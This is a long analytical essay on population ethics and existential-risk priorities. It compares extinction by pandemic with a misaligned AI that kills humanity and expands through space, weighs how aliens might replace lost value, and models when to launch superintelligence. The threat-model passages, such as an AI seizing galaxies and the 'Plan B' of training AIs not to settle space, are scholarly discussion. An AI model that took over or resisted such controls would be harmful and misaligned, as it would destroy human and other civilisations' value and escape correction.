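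In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to people who would welcome an AI successor. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on computers and have values nothing like ours. But they oppose handing the future to the first superintelligence we build, because they think it would probably not care about other minds at all.

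They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance. If we want a universe with many kinds of civilisation, we can't give complete control to a mind that would use its head start to prevent the others from existing. They think most minds that could take over would not value diversity, so a cosmopolitan has to be selective about successors. Any value that an AI stopped other civilisations from creating would be a further loss, which m doesn't measure.

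They also don't think the future would be better if the AI's goals were complicated. Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows of human-shaped figures that perform elaborate dances and never make the same sound twice. The AI feels nothing, and there is no audience. The shows are far more complex than a pile of paperclips but worth just as little.

Neither side can support its predictions with an example of a superintelligence. Barnett's case holds only if training on human data has a lasting effect on what an AI wants, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect any resemblance to human wants to be too loose to matter.

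Setting humanity at 1 could also lead us to overrate a human future, since aligned AI might serve its owners well but have a bad life itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them aligned without mistreating them. If humans filled space with miserable digital servants, an AI civilisation that treated its members decently could have an m well above 1.

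### How much depends on consciousness

If only conscious beings can have good or bad lives, as hedonistic utilitarians believe, a galaxy of unconscious machines is worth nothing however much they achieve. Preference utilitarians care whether beings get what they want, and Barnett points out that on this view it may not matter much whether those beings are conscious. The same AI could therefore have an m of 0 under hedonistic utilitarianism and close to 1 under preference utilitarianism.

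Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious. He points out that many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it probably isn't very rare. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and that a computer could process information the same way a brain does.

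Soares thinks human consciousness is a fairly accidental result of our evolutionary history. To show that a powerful system can pursue a goal successfully without being conscious, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets time whenever they fail to produce a chosen result. From the outside it would seem to plan brilliantly and overcome every obstacle, though it does no thinking. The example doesn't settle whether the AIs that people actually build will be conscious, since they can't reset time and have to process a lot of information instead.

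Octopuses are better evidence about aliens than about AI, because they evolved under many of the same pressures as we did. Barnett thinks AIs that learn to act in complex physical environments could face similar pressures. Soares is 90% confident that if we created hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He is less sure about aliens. Assuming he isn't hugely mistaken about consciousness, he puts the chance that many advanced species are conscious at between a quarter and a third.

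That low figure is consistent with his 43% chance that aliens would produce a Pretty Good future, because he doesn't think aliens need feelings to be worth having around. His best guess is that the most common kind of alien is unconscious but still does something interesting with its galaxies, and he thinks we might prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one. On the total view, only welfare matters, so if welfare requires feelings, these aliens' galaxies would be worth nothing unless the aliens created conscious beings. People who hold that view should therefore expect a lower value of a than his odds suggest.

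John doubts there is a precise fact about which systems are conscious. He thinks scientists will replace our everyday idea of consciousness with exact descriptions of computation, and that people will then have to choose which computations matter and how much. They could agree on how to measure pleasure and still disagree about its value. One person might value three units of pleasure three times as much as one unit, and another a hundred times as much. If people choose in very different ways, most futures will look nearly worthless to most of them.

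He also expects our descendants to design AI for practical purposes and to care little about whether it is conscious. Humans could then fill space with productive but unconscious machines without losing control. In that case, the future that sets the standard of 1 would contain very little value, and a future made by conscious aliens might be far better.

### If there are moral truths to discover

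Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, much as mathematical claims are. If they are right, aliens and AIs might discover the same moral truths as our descendants, and a and m could both be close to 1. Moral anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Finnveden noted in 2019 that, on this view, we may have reason to expect a better future from humans than from aliens, because other humans are more likely to share our values. An alien who reasoned the same way would assign 1 to its own species and a lower value to humanity.

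But realism alone doesn't guarantee that everyone converges on the same values. John adds that civilisations have to start out in a way that leads them to the truth, reach it before anyone fixes their values for good, and be strongly motivated to act on it. He gives these conditions chances of 20%, 30% and 40%. If his guesses are right, humanity has only a 2.4% chance of converging on the truth even if realism is true. He gives the relevant kind of realism only a one-in-10,000 chance.

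Soares goes further and says that a moral code written in the stars would give us no reason to follow it unless something in us already cared about doing so. A superintelligence could understand such a code perfectly and ignore it. For m to be high, the AI has to care about what is good, and moral realism does not settle whether it will.

An anti-realist needn't think that aliens or AIs are worthless either. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible can be satisfied with anyone who creates it. As a person's values become more specific, the gap widens between humanity and its replacements, but also between that person and the rest of humanity. John thinks at most a handful of people share his exact values, and he doubts that careful reflection would lead others to adopt them. By his values, both aliens and our own descendants might achieve almost nothing.

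### Futures worse than an empty galaxy

Some replacements for humanity could do more harm than good, which would make a or m negative. If others would use 60% of humanity's resources and their relative quality is −0.5, the net loss from extinction is H × (1 + 0.3), or 130% of humanity's contribution. Evidence that there are no aliens would then be good news. A misaligned AI with an m of −1 would prevent all the value humanity would have created and add an equal amount of harm.

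In a 2023 comment that Riché quotes, MacAskill points out that an AI that promotes suffering would be far worse than one that promotes something valueless. An AI might also cause suffering without wanting to. If AIs create conscious workers only because such workers are efficient, as Barnett suggests they might, some of those workers could be in pain because that is efficient too.

We can't assume that a future made by creatures like us would contain less suffering. Tomasik suggests that machines built by human descendants might suffer more, in ways we would recognise, because their minds would be more like ours. DiGiovanni considers the possibility that beings with values unrelated to ours would create less of what we value and less of what we hate. But he doubts they would create much less of what we hate, because he thinks bad things may be simpler to produce than good ones.

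The weight we give to suffering can change the ranking. Suppose each galaxy contains 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering under humans, 50 and 2 under aliens, and none of either under an unconscious AI. If happiness and suffering count equally, a human galaxy is worth 99, an alien one 48 and the AI's 0. If each unit of suffering counts 200 times as much as a unit of happiness, the galaxies are worth −100, −350 and 0, so the AI's ranks first.

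In that last case, the aliens' relative quality would be −350 divided by −100, or 3.5, which makes them look better than humanity even though they are much worse. Setting humanity at 1 makes sense only if humanity's future is good. People who expect it to be bad have to compare the values directly.

An unlikely outcome can matter as much as a common one if it is terrible enough. Soares gives Strong Dystopia a chance below 0.5% in every scenario, because he thinks it would require a mind that actively worked against human values. But if aliens had a 0.4% chance of producing it, and it were ten times as bad as Strong Utopia is good, that would subtract 0.04 from their expected value of 0.016 on the first set of values, and a would be negative.

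## How the measure changes which risks come first

If we count deaths, or only humanity's own contribution, a pandemic that kills everyone (case B) is as bad as a misaligned AI that kills everyone and expands into space (case C). If we count total value, the AI may be several times worse, because it also keeps others out of the space humanity would have used. Someone with a limited budget might then do more good by working on AI than on pandemics.

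### Evira's argument

In a short Effective Altruism Forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, the user Evira argues that we should put more effort into preventing an AI takeover because it would lose more value than a pandemic that wiped out humanity. After such a pandemic, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies that humanity would have settled. After an AI takeover they probably couldn't, because the AI would take those resources for itself. The aliens might well create things we value. Humans came to value fun and learning because these helped our ancestors survive, and the same may have happened elsewhere.

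Evira imagines one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies, each able to reach its own hundred and its neighbours'. A neighbour could settle our hundred galaxies if a pandemic killed us, but not if an AI killed us and turned the galaxies into paperclips. The AI would cause this loss just by holding our galaxies, without attacking other civilisations or stopping new ones from evolving.

One reader used Finnveden's figure of about 70% for the recovered share and calculated that preventing the AI takeover would be about three times as good as preventing extinction. The calculation assumes that aliens would use the space as well as we would, that the AI would create nothing of value, and that whoever reaches a region first keeps it. Evira accepted that the argument would matter less if civilisations are so rare that none could ever reach us.

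Another reader thought many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens. A single superintelligence that seized everything would be a serious obstacle to them, though a stronger civilisation might defeat it or trade with it. But researchers have described other ways for AI to go wrong, and it is hard to tell whether these would lead to expansion into space. The reader didn't think anyone should be more than 90% confident about any feature of the aftermath, since nobody has yet built an AI that could cause such a catastrophe.

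Riché gives some reasons why an AI might destroy humanity without going on to settle space. An AI may be able to do the intellectual work needed to kill everyone before machines can do the manual work that keeps it running, so killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and surviving. Developers may also train early AIs not to care about their own survival.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a chance *e* of leading to expansion, and otherwise leaves space as empty as a pandemic would. If others would replace 70% of humanity's contribution, a pandemic loses 30% of it, and an AI catastrophe loses

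*e* × 100% + (1 − *e*) × 30%

At an *e* of 90%, the AI catastrophe is 3.1 times as bad as the pandemic. At 50% it is 2.2 times as bad, and at 10% it is 1.2 times as bad.

A risk's priority depends on how far the damage spreads, not on which technology causes it. Evira groups nanotechnology with pandemics, but another forum post, *Not all x-risk is the same*, groups runaway self-copying machines with AI because they might also spread through space. This post sorts disasters by whether they kill only humans, all life on Earth, or all life within reach. It assumes that the universe will remain usable for 100 billion years. It also assumes that if only humans die, a new species from Earth takes over after half a billion years and creates 70% as much value per year as we would have, and that if all life on Earth dies, aliens take over after 50 billion years and create 20% as much.

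On these guesses, the three disasters lose about 30%, 90% and 100% of the value humanity would have created. (The post gives 95% for the second, but its inputs imply 90%.) The worst is again about three times as bad as the mildest, but here the difference comes almost entirely from a new species on Earth. With aliens alone, the ratio would be 100 to 90, or about 1.1. So the two estimates of "about three" don't support each other.

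### The ratio between the two disasters

For each unit of value humanity would have created, case B loses 1 − ra and case C loses 1 − m, where r is the recovered share and a and m are the relative quality of other civilisations' use and the AI's. The AI catastrophe is therefore worse than the pandemic by a factor of

(1 − m) / (1 − ra)

| r | a | m | Loss in case B | Loss in case C | Ratio of C to B |
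|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0 | 16% | 100% | 6.3 |
| 0.84 | 0.1 | 0 | 92% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 0.84 | −0.5 | 0 | 142% | 100% | 0.7 |
| 0.84 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 3.1 |

Case C is worse only if m is less than ra. In the last row, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce the ratio to 0.6, making the pandemic worse than the AI.

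The ratio can be large only if r and a are both high. If m is 0, C is at least twice as bad as B only when ra is at least 0.5. If others would use our galaxies about as well as we would, r matters most. Raising it from 0.84 to 0.92 doubles the ratio again, to 12.5. But if their use would be worth only a tenth of ours, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1, even if they recover everything. So someone as pessimistic about aliens as Soares should care little about r, while someone who thinks we are probably alone can mostly ignore a.

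These figures cover only the resources humanity would have used. Suppose r is 0.7 and a is 1, and the AI also takes space from others. If that space would have been worth 20% of humanity's contribution, C loses 120% of that contribution and the ratio rises from 3.3 to 4.

When we are unsure about r, we must average the losses before dividing. In the earlier example, we have an even chance of being alone with 100 units or crowded with 5, all recoverable. If a is 1 and m is 0, case B loses 50 units on average and case C loses 52.5, a ratio of 1.05. If we give the crowded possibility a thousand times as much weight, to allow for copies of us, the weighted losses become 50 and 2,550, a ratio of 51. Most of the disagreement about priorities can therefore come from anthropic reasoning, even among people who agree about the astronomy and about what aliens would do.

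We also can't average r and a separately if they are correlated. Perhaps only cooperative species can settle space, and such species would be both common there and good at creating value. Suppose r and a are equally likely to be both 0.9 or both 0.1. Multiplying their averages, 0.5 each, implies that others would replace 25% of our contribution. But the average of the two products, 0.81 and 0.01, is 0.41, so the ratio is 1.7 instead of 1.3. If instead the most aggressive settlers made the worst use of what they took, r might be 0.9 when a was 0.1, and 0.1 when a was 0.9. Others would then replace only 9%, and the ratio would be 1.1. These examples assume that humanity would use the same amount in every case. Otherwise, we also have to weight each possibility by that amount.

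### Ranking the five cases

The table ranks the cases from worst (1) to least bad. Both total-value columns assume that m is 0. The first also assumes that others would recover 70% of humanity's resources and use them as well as we would. The second assumes that they would recover 84% and do half as much harm with each unit as we would do good with it.

| Case | Deaths | Humanity's contribution | Total value, others good | Total value, others harmful |
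|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic, survivors rebuild | 3 | 4= | 4= | 4= |
| B: pandemic kills everyone | 1= | 1= | 2= | 1= |
| C: misaligned AI expands | 1= | 1= | 1 | 3 |
| D: permanent dictatorship | 4= | 3 | 2= | 1= |
| E: flourishing successors | 4= | 4= | 4= | 4= |

Case D changes rank the most. It ranks last by deaths, but by total value it is about as bad as a pandemic that kills everyone (case B), since both leave space empty. If humanity's most likely replacement is a new species on Earth, D could be somewhat worse than B, because a dictatorship that lasted as long as the planet was habitable could stop that species from taking over.

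Case A ranks low only if the survivors rebuild something as good as what they lost. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, doubt that we can count on this. The social progress of the last few centuries seems unusual, and we hardly understand what caused it, so we can't be confident that it would resume after a collapse. Survivors short of resources might also race each other to build advanced AI, in which case A could lead to case C.

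### Survival or quality

Riché draws a broader conclusion than Evira. If other civilisations would mostly replace us, he thinks we should worry less about whether a civilisation from Earth ever settles space and more about how good it would be if it did. He multiplies his 84% estimate of r by a guess of 90% for a, and concludes that others would replace about 75% of the value we lost. Preventing a pandemic from killing everyone would then be worth only about a quarter as much in the long run as it would be if nobody replaced us.

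In his more optimistic scenario, there is a 50% chance of an aligned expansion from Earth, a 25% chance of a misaligned one, and a 25% chance of none. An aligned expansion is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. If an expansion happens, it has a two-in-three chance of being aligned, so it is worth 0.67 on average. If there were no expansion from Earth, others would create 75% of that value, or 0.5. The table shows how much we gain by making one outcome happen instead of another.

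| Change | Gain if others create nothing | Gain if others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| An average expansion instead of none | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| An aligned expansion instead of a misaligned one | 1 | 1 |
| No expansion instead of a misaligned one | 0 | 0.5 |

Preventing pandemics mainly makes the first change. AI alignment research can make the second, whose value rises from 1.5 to 6 times that of the first. The third is what Riché calls a "Plan B", which is to try to stop an AI from expanding if we can't align it. For example, developers might give early AIs a strong preference against settling space, and remove it once they were sure they could correct the AIs' goals.

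On these figures, case C is only twice as bad as case B when both are measured against an aligned expansion. This ratio is lower than in the table of ratios because Riché compares other civilisations with an average expansion from Earth, which includes the chance that Earth's expansion goes wrong. Other civilisations may build misaligned AIs too.

That point also answers a more troubling objection. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* notes that preventing pandemics or nuclear war raises the chance that advanced humans will one day create something that kills every alien civilisation, whereas reducing AI risk lowers it. Suppose that aliens would replace 70% of the value of a successful human future if humans went extinct, and that a surviving humanity has a 40% chance of losing control to a worthless AI that expands. Survival would then be worth 0.6 and extinction 0.7. But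 this calculation assumes that aliens never fail. If they also have a 40% chance of failure, extinction is worth 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, and survival is better. We would need evidence that humanity is unusually likely to fail for this argument to count against saving it.

Riché also wonders whether some safety work could backfire. Controls that stop a weak AI from killing everyone might give people time to build a stronger one that can both kill everyone and expand. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits. He acknowledges that none of this changes the case for preventing pandemics and nuclear war for the sake of people alive today.

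*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* considers what would follow if we discovered morally valuable aliens nearby. It argues that humanity's future would then make little difference to the total value, since another civilisation would fill the gap if we died out, and most of what we gained by expanding would come at another civilisation's expense. But the same reasoning makes a misaligned AI worse, because it would take space from other civilisations without putting it to good use. When someone asked why releasing a misaligned AI wasn't much like letting another civilisation take over, Riché replied that another civilisation still has a chance of aligning its AI with good values, whereas with a misaligned AI that chance is already gone.

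### How this differs from MacAskill's argument

MacAskill also wants more work on the quality of the future, but his main argument doesn't depend on aliens. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as guaranteeing survival.

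MacAskill uses "surviving" to mean avoiding both extinction and a misaligned AI takeover, because he treats the futures that follow either one as worth roughly zero. On this definition, cases B and C are both failures to survive, and AI alignment research, like pandemic prevention, is work on survival. Riché counts a misaligned AI that settles space as a bad expansion from Earth, so for him alignment research improves the quality of the future. Two people could therefore agree that we should focus on quality and still disagree about whether that means more work on alignment.

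This confused people in a 2025 online debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures where we survive. In *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week*, one participant complained about a footnote under which an AI takeover that killed all biological humans didn't count as extinction if the AI survived. The participant ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning of extinction, so voters weren't all answering the same question.

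Taking other civilisations into account strengthens MacAskill's argument, but only for some risks. Suppose other civilisations would replace 70% of the value humanity is likely to achieve. If the 20% risk in his example came entirely from pandemics, removing it would add only 0.6% of the best feasible future instead of 2%. If it came entirely from AIs that expand, removing it would still add 2%.

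MacAskill and Trammell discuss replacement directly in *The basic case for better futures* (2025), a longer version of the argument, which MacAskill (2026) reposted as *Supplement*. They think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop civilisation if only humans died out. If no intelligent life from Earth settled our part of space, they think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would. If the other species and aliens each had an independent 50% chance of settling all of it, r would be 0.75.

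Aliens also complicate the definitions. MacAskill and Trammell first define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and failure to survive as a future where this difference is close to zero. But a misaligned AI that displaces good aliens makes a large negative difference, so that future would count as survival. They avoid this by assigning zero value to a future in which worthless AIs take over and spread. On that scale, however, a future in which a pandemic wipes out humanity and good aliens later settle the space is worth well above zero. So if aliens would make good use of the space, a single category for near-worthless futures can't easily contain both B and C.

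Another of their arguments applies to both disasters. A world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future we saved is only 1.9% of the best, down from 10% before we learned this.

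### What a factor of three can settle

The ratio measures how much worse one catastrophe is than another, but to set priorities we also need to know how likely each is and how much our efforts would reduce the risk. If r is 0.7, a is 1 and m is 0, preventing case C is worth 3.3 times as much as preventing case B. But if an extra million dollars would reduce the chance of B by four in a billion and the chance of C by one in a billion, we should still spend it on B. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that problems which seem at all solvable often differ in tractability by up to a factor of a hundred. Such differences could easily outweigh a factor of three, so it determines which risk comes first only when the two are otherwise fairly close.

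Priorities also depend on how many other people are working on a problem. People who don't want to die have the same selfish reason to prevent B as to prevent C. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. But very few people would pay to slightly improve the future that a misaligned AI creates after killing us all. Work like Riché's Plan B may therefore remain neglected even if governments start spending heavily on AI safety.

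Aird thinks other moral agents should make little practical difference. This is easier to accept for existential risk as a whole than for the choice between B and C. Halving the long-run value of pandemic prevention might still leave it well worth funding, but it could change which of two similar projects to fund first. An astrobiologist who read Riché's argument thought we understand the origins of life and consciousness too poorly to base any priorities on aliens. Another reader replied that distrusting our best guess is no reason to set the effect to zero, and thought we might not be justified in saying whether such work does good or harm overall.

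Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise a more specific problem for Evira's argument. They expect other civilisations to create a worse balance of good and bad than humans would. The table is based on the assumptions that others have a 50% chance of replacing us and would create the same total amount of good and bad as we would, but at half our ratio of good to bad.

| Humanity's good and bad | Value of humanity's future | Value of others' future, if they come | Expected value after extinction | Gain from human survival |
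|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 60 | 33 | 17 | 43 |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | −14 | −7 | 27 |
| 40 and 60 | −20 | −50 | −25 | 5 |

In the first row, the possibility of replacement makes human survival less important. In the second, it makes survival more important, because the newcomers would do more harm than good. A pandemic would then be worse than an AI that filled space with nothing of value, since the AI would keep the newcomers out. In the third row, even someone who expects humanity's future to be bad has reason to prevent extinction, because the alternative is worse. The pattern depends on others being worse than us, but several people who read a draft of the article told Brauner and Grosse-Holz that they didn't expect their own considered values to depend on anything specifically human.

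Work against pandemics and nuclear war also prevents catastrophes that fall short of extinction and are far more likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that, over the long run, preventing these catastrophes is worth about half as much as preventing extinction. They don't expect the same benefit from work on misaligned AI, because they think misaligned AI is more likely to cause complete extinction than a partial collapse.

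This could remove most of the gap between B and C. If r is 0.7 and a is 1, preventing extinction by pandemic saves 30% of humanity's contribution. Suppose preventing smaller catastrophes saves another 50%, which others can't recover because the survivors would still settle our galaxies but use them less well. The total is 80%, so preventing an expanding AI would be only 1.25 times as valuable. The 50% is a guess, but leaving out these benefits would overstate the case for moving money from pandemics to AI because of aliens.

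### Cooperation with distant civilisations

If aliens would create nothing we value, a is 0 and the ratio falls to 1. One of Evira's readers thought the argument might still work through evidential cooperation, which treats our choice as evidence about what distant agents who reason as we do will choose.

Suppose a distant civilisation shares our values, but its neighbours don't. Our own neighbours don't share our values either, but they do share those of a civilisation somewhere else. If we work especially hard to stop an AI that would take our neighbours' space, we gain nothing by our own standards. But we learn that civilisations which reason as we do are probably making the same effort, and some of them will be protecting neighbours who want what we want.

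A causal decision theorist would reject this, and even an evidential decision theorist would have to believe that enough distant civilisations think about the question as we do to accept it. The benefits would also lie mostly outside the accessible universe, where the total-value measure doesn't count them.

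## What the choice of measure does to the case for precaution

Precaution usually causes delay. If a government holds back a dangerous technology until it is safer, people wait longer for its benefits. The total view might seem to rule out any waiting, because on Bostrom's figures each second of delay in settling our local supercluster wastes enough resources for more than ten trillion biological lives.

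### Delay against risk

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom granted that this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but he concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses only a tiny share of the value they could hold, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

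We can reconstruct this figure by supposing that the resources stay usable for T years and produce value at a steady rate. If humanity has a chance p of avoiding catastrophe and starts D years late, it can expect to achieve this share of the possible value:

p × (1 − D/T)

Raising p by 0.01 makes up for a delay of

D = T × 0.01 / (p + 0.01)

If T is a billion years and p is 99%, the delay is 10 million years. If p is 50%, it is almost 20 million. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause reduces the future's value by about one part in 100 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than that.

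The argument assumes that value adds up across people and counts equally whenever it occurs, though Bostrom thinks it survives if both assumptions are relaxed somewhat. He summed it up as a rule to minimise existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi reply that nobody should follow only this rule unless the likely futures divide sharply into two groups by value. The phrase "astronomical waste" originally referred to the value lost through delay. The encyclopaedia entry *Astronomical waste* points out that people now usually use it for the value lost by failing to settle space at all, and suggests calling that "astronomical stakes" instead.

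### When others can use the space

Other civilisations affect both sides of this comparison. They might replace some of the value lost if we die out, but they might also take space from us while we wait.

Suppose we have neighbours in every direction and would meet them 250 million light years from Earth, roughly the size of the region Soares thinks is at stake for us. Suppose also that everyone spreads at close to the speed of light, that resources again last a billion years, and, for simplicity, that space does not expand. If we start a million years late, our neighbours get half a million light years further before we meet, so our region shrinks by about 0.6%. If we die out, they fill the whole region, but on average they reach each part of it 125 million years later than we would have. That delay wastes an eighth of the resources, so the recovered share is 87.5%.

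The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to reduce each risk by one percentage point, if survival is otherwise nearly certain. In the misaligned AI case, the AI occupies our region and creates nothing of value.

| Other civilisations | Pandemic that kills everyone | Misaligned AI that expands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million years | 10 million years |
| Neighbours who use space as well as we would | 1.3 million | 10 million |
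| Neighbours who use it half as well | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |
| Neighbours who create nothing of value | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |

If our neighbours are half as good as us, waiting a million years reduces humanity's contribution by 0.1% because resources go unused, and by another 0.3% because the neighbours use the space we lose to them less well than we would. Extinction by pandemic reduces it by 56%, so lowering the probability of that extinction by one percentage point preserves 0.56% and justifies a delay of up to 1.4 million years.

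Someone who counts only humanity's own contribution would use the last row whatever the neighbours were like, because any space we lose to them is a complete loss. On the total-value measure, we lose almost no value when good neighbours take space, because they replace most of what we would have done there. Delay and preventing a pandemic therefore both matter less, and only the AI risk still justifies waiting the full 10 million years.

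Bostrom's conclusion holds in every row, because the delays people propose are much shorter than a million years. Even at the lowest figure, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by four in ten million. A 50-year delay that removes a whole percentage point of risk would stop being worthwhile only if others replaced all but about five millionths of what we lost. A 2007 blog post, also called *Astronomical waste*, warned that people who haven't thought carefully about the Fermi paradox may overestimate how likely it is that others already occupy most of the universe. That mistake would lead them to undervalue precaution against extinction, but it makes little difference to whether a realistic delay is worthwhile.

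### What governments should pay for people alive today

A measure that counts only existing people gives a weaker reason for caution. In 2003, Bostrom noted that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss was broadly comparable to the harm from poverty and disease, so someone with a person-affecting view should treat existential risk as very important but not overriding.

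Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this is already enough to justify far more spending. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply at least a 17% risk of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

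"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It estimates that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

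These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The reduction in risk is the hardest number to check. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence as well as ours does, and judging that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The case for the pandemic measures depends less on this kind of judgment. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

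Shulman and Thornley worry that the argument from astronomical value would justify excessive spending on precaution. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at $7 million each, reducing existential risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 7 × 10¹⁹ dollars, or about 700,000 years of the world's current economic output. If other civilisations replaced 84% of the loss, the reduction would still be worth more than 100,000 years of output. A government that acted on this valuation might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments could add refuges and similar projects as far as citizens were willing to pay for them.

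One reply is that a government can also appeal to moral views that don't depend on astronomical numbers, such as the view that no generation should end everything that earlier generations passed on. Shulman and Thornley's proposal allows for that, but their calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no reason to spend money preventing the permanent dictatorship in case D.

### When people alive today should want superintelligence

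The measures diverge more sharply on technologies that could save lives as well as end them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers what existing people should want, leaving aside future generations, aliens and other matters Bostrom calls "arcane". He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure ageing.

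In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Launching it now increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

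But people could also wait for the risk to fall. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people who want to live as long as possible should wait about 8 months before launching superintelligence if the initial risk is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%. Bostrom's formula implies that in both cases they launch when the risk reaches about 19%. If they waited longer, they would lose more by dying of other causes than they would gain from further safety work. If research instead halved the risk every year, they would wait 2.6 years from an initial risk of 20% and launch at about 3%.

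Bostrom left the same question for future generations to later work, but a simple version of his model gives a very different answer. Keep the 20% initial risk and the 10% yearly progress. Assume that an aligned superintelligence would secure humanity's future, and that a misaligned one would create nothing and keep others out. While we wait, there is a constant yearly chance b that something else causes human extinction. Others would then replace a share ra of the loss. If s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 a year, we should launch when the risk falls to

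b × (1 − ra) / (b + s)

The table applies this to a b of 0.1%. In the last row b is zero, so the only loss from waiting is one billionth of the future per year.

| What counts | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | 19% | 8 months |
| Total value, if nobody would replace us | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Total value, if others would replace 70% | 0.3% | 40 years |
| Total value, with no other risk of extinction | One in 100 million | 160 years |

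The chance that others would replace us makes a longer wait worthwhile, because it reduces the loss from a pandemic but not from a misaligned AI. These waits would be shorter if the risk of extinction from other causes were higher, and the estimates leave out any harm a pause might do.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive development into secret military programmes, or require an enforcement system that turns totalitarian. Algorithms and hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that stage and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Someone who cares about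 total value can agree with that pause but would usually want it to last longer.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though at 58 he is closer to old age than most of the people whose lives the model would extend. A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the surgery comparison as though it settled policy, when the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that we should work out what it implies.

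The simplest model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people, since both leave the same average life expectancy. Few people who would consider taking that gamble for themselves would impose those certain deaths on others. Bostrom's later models allow for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, and this favors somewhat more caution. They don't account for a right not to be killed.

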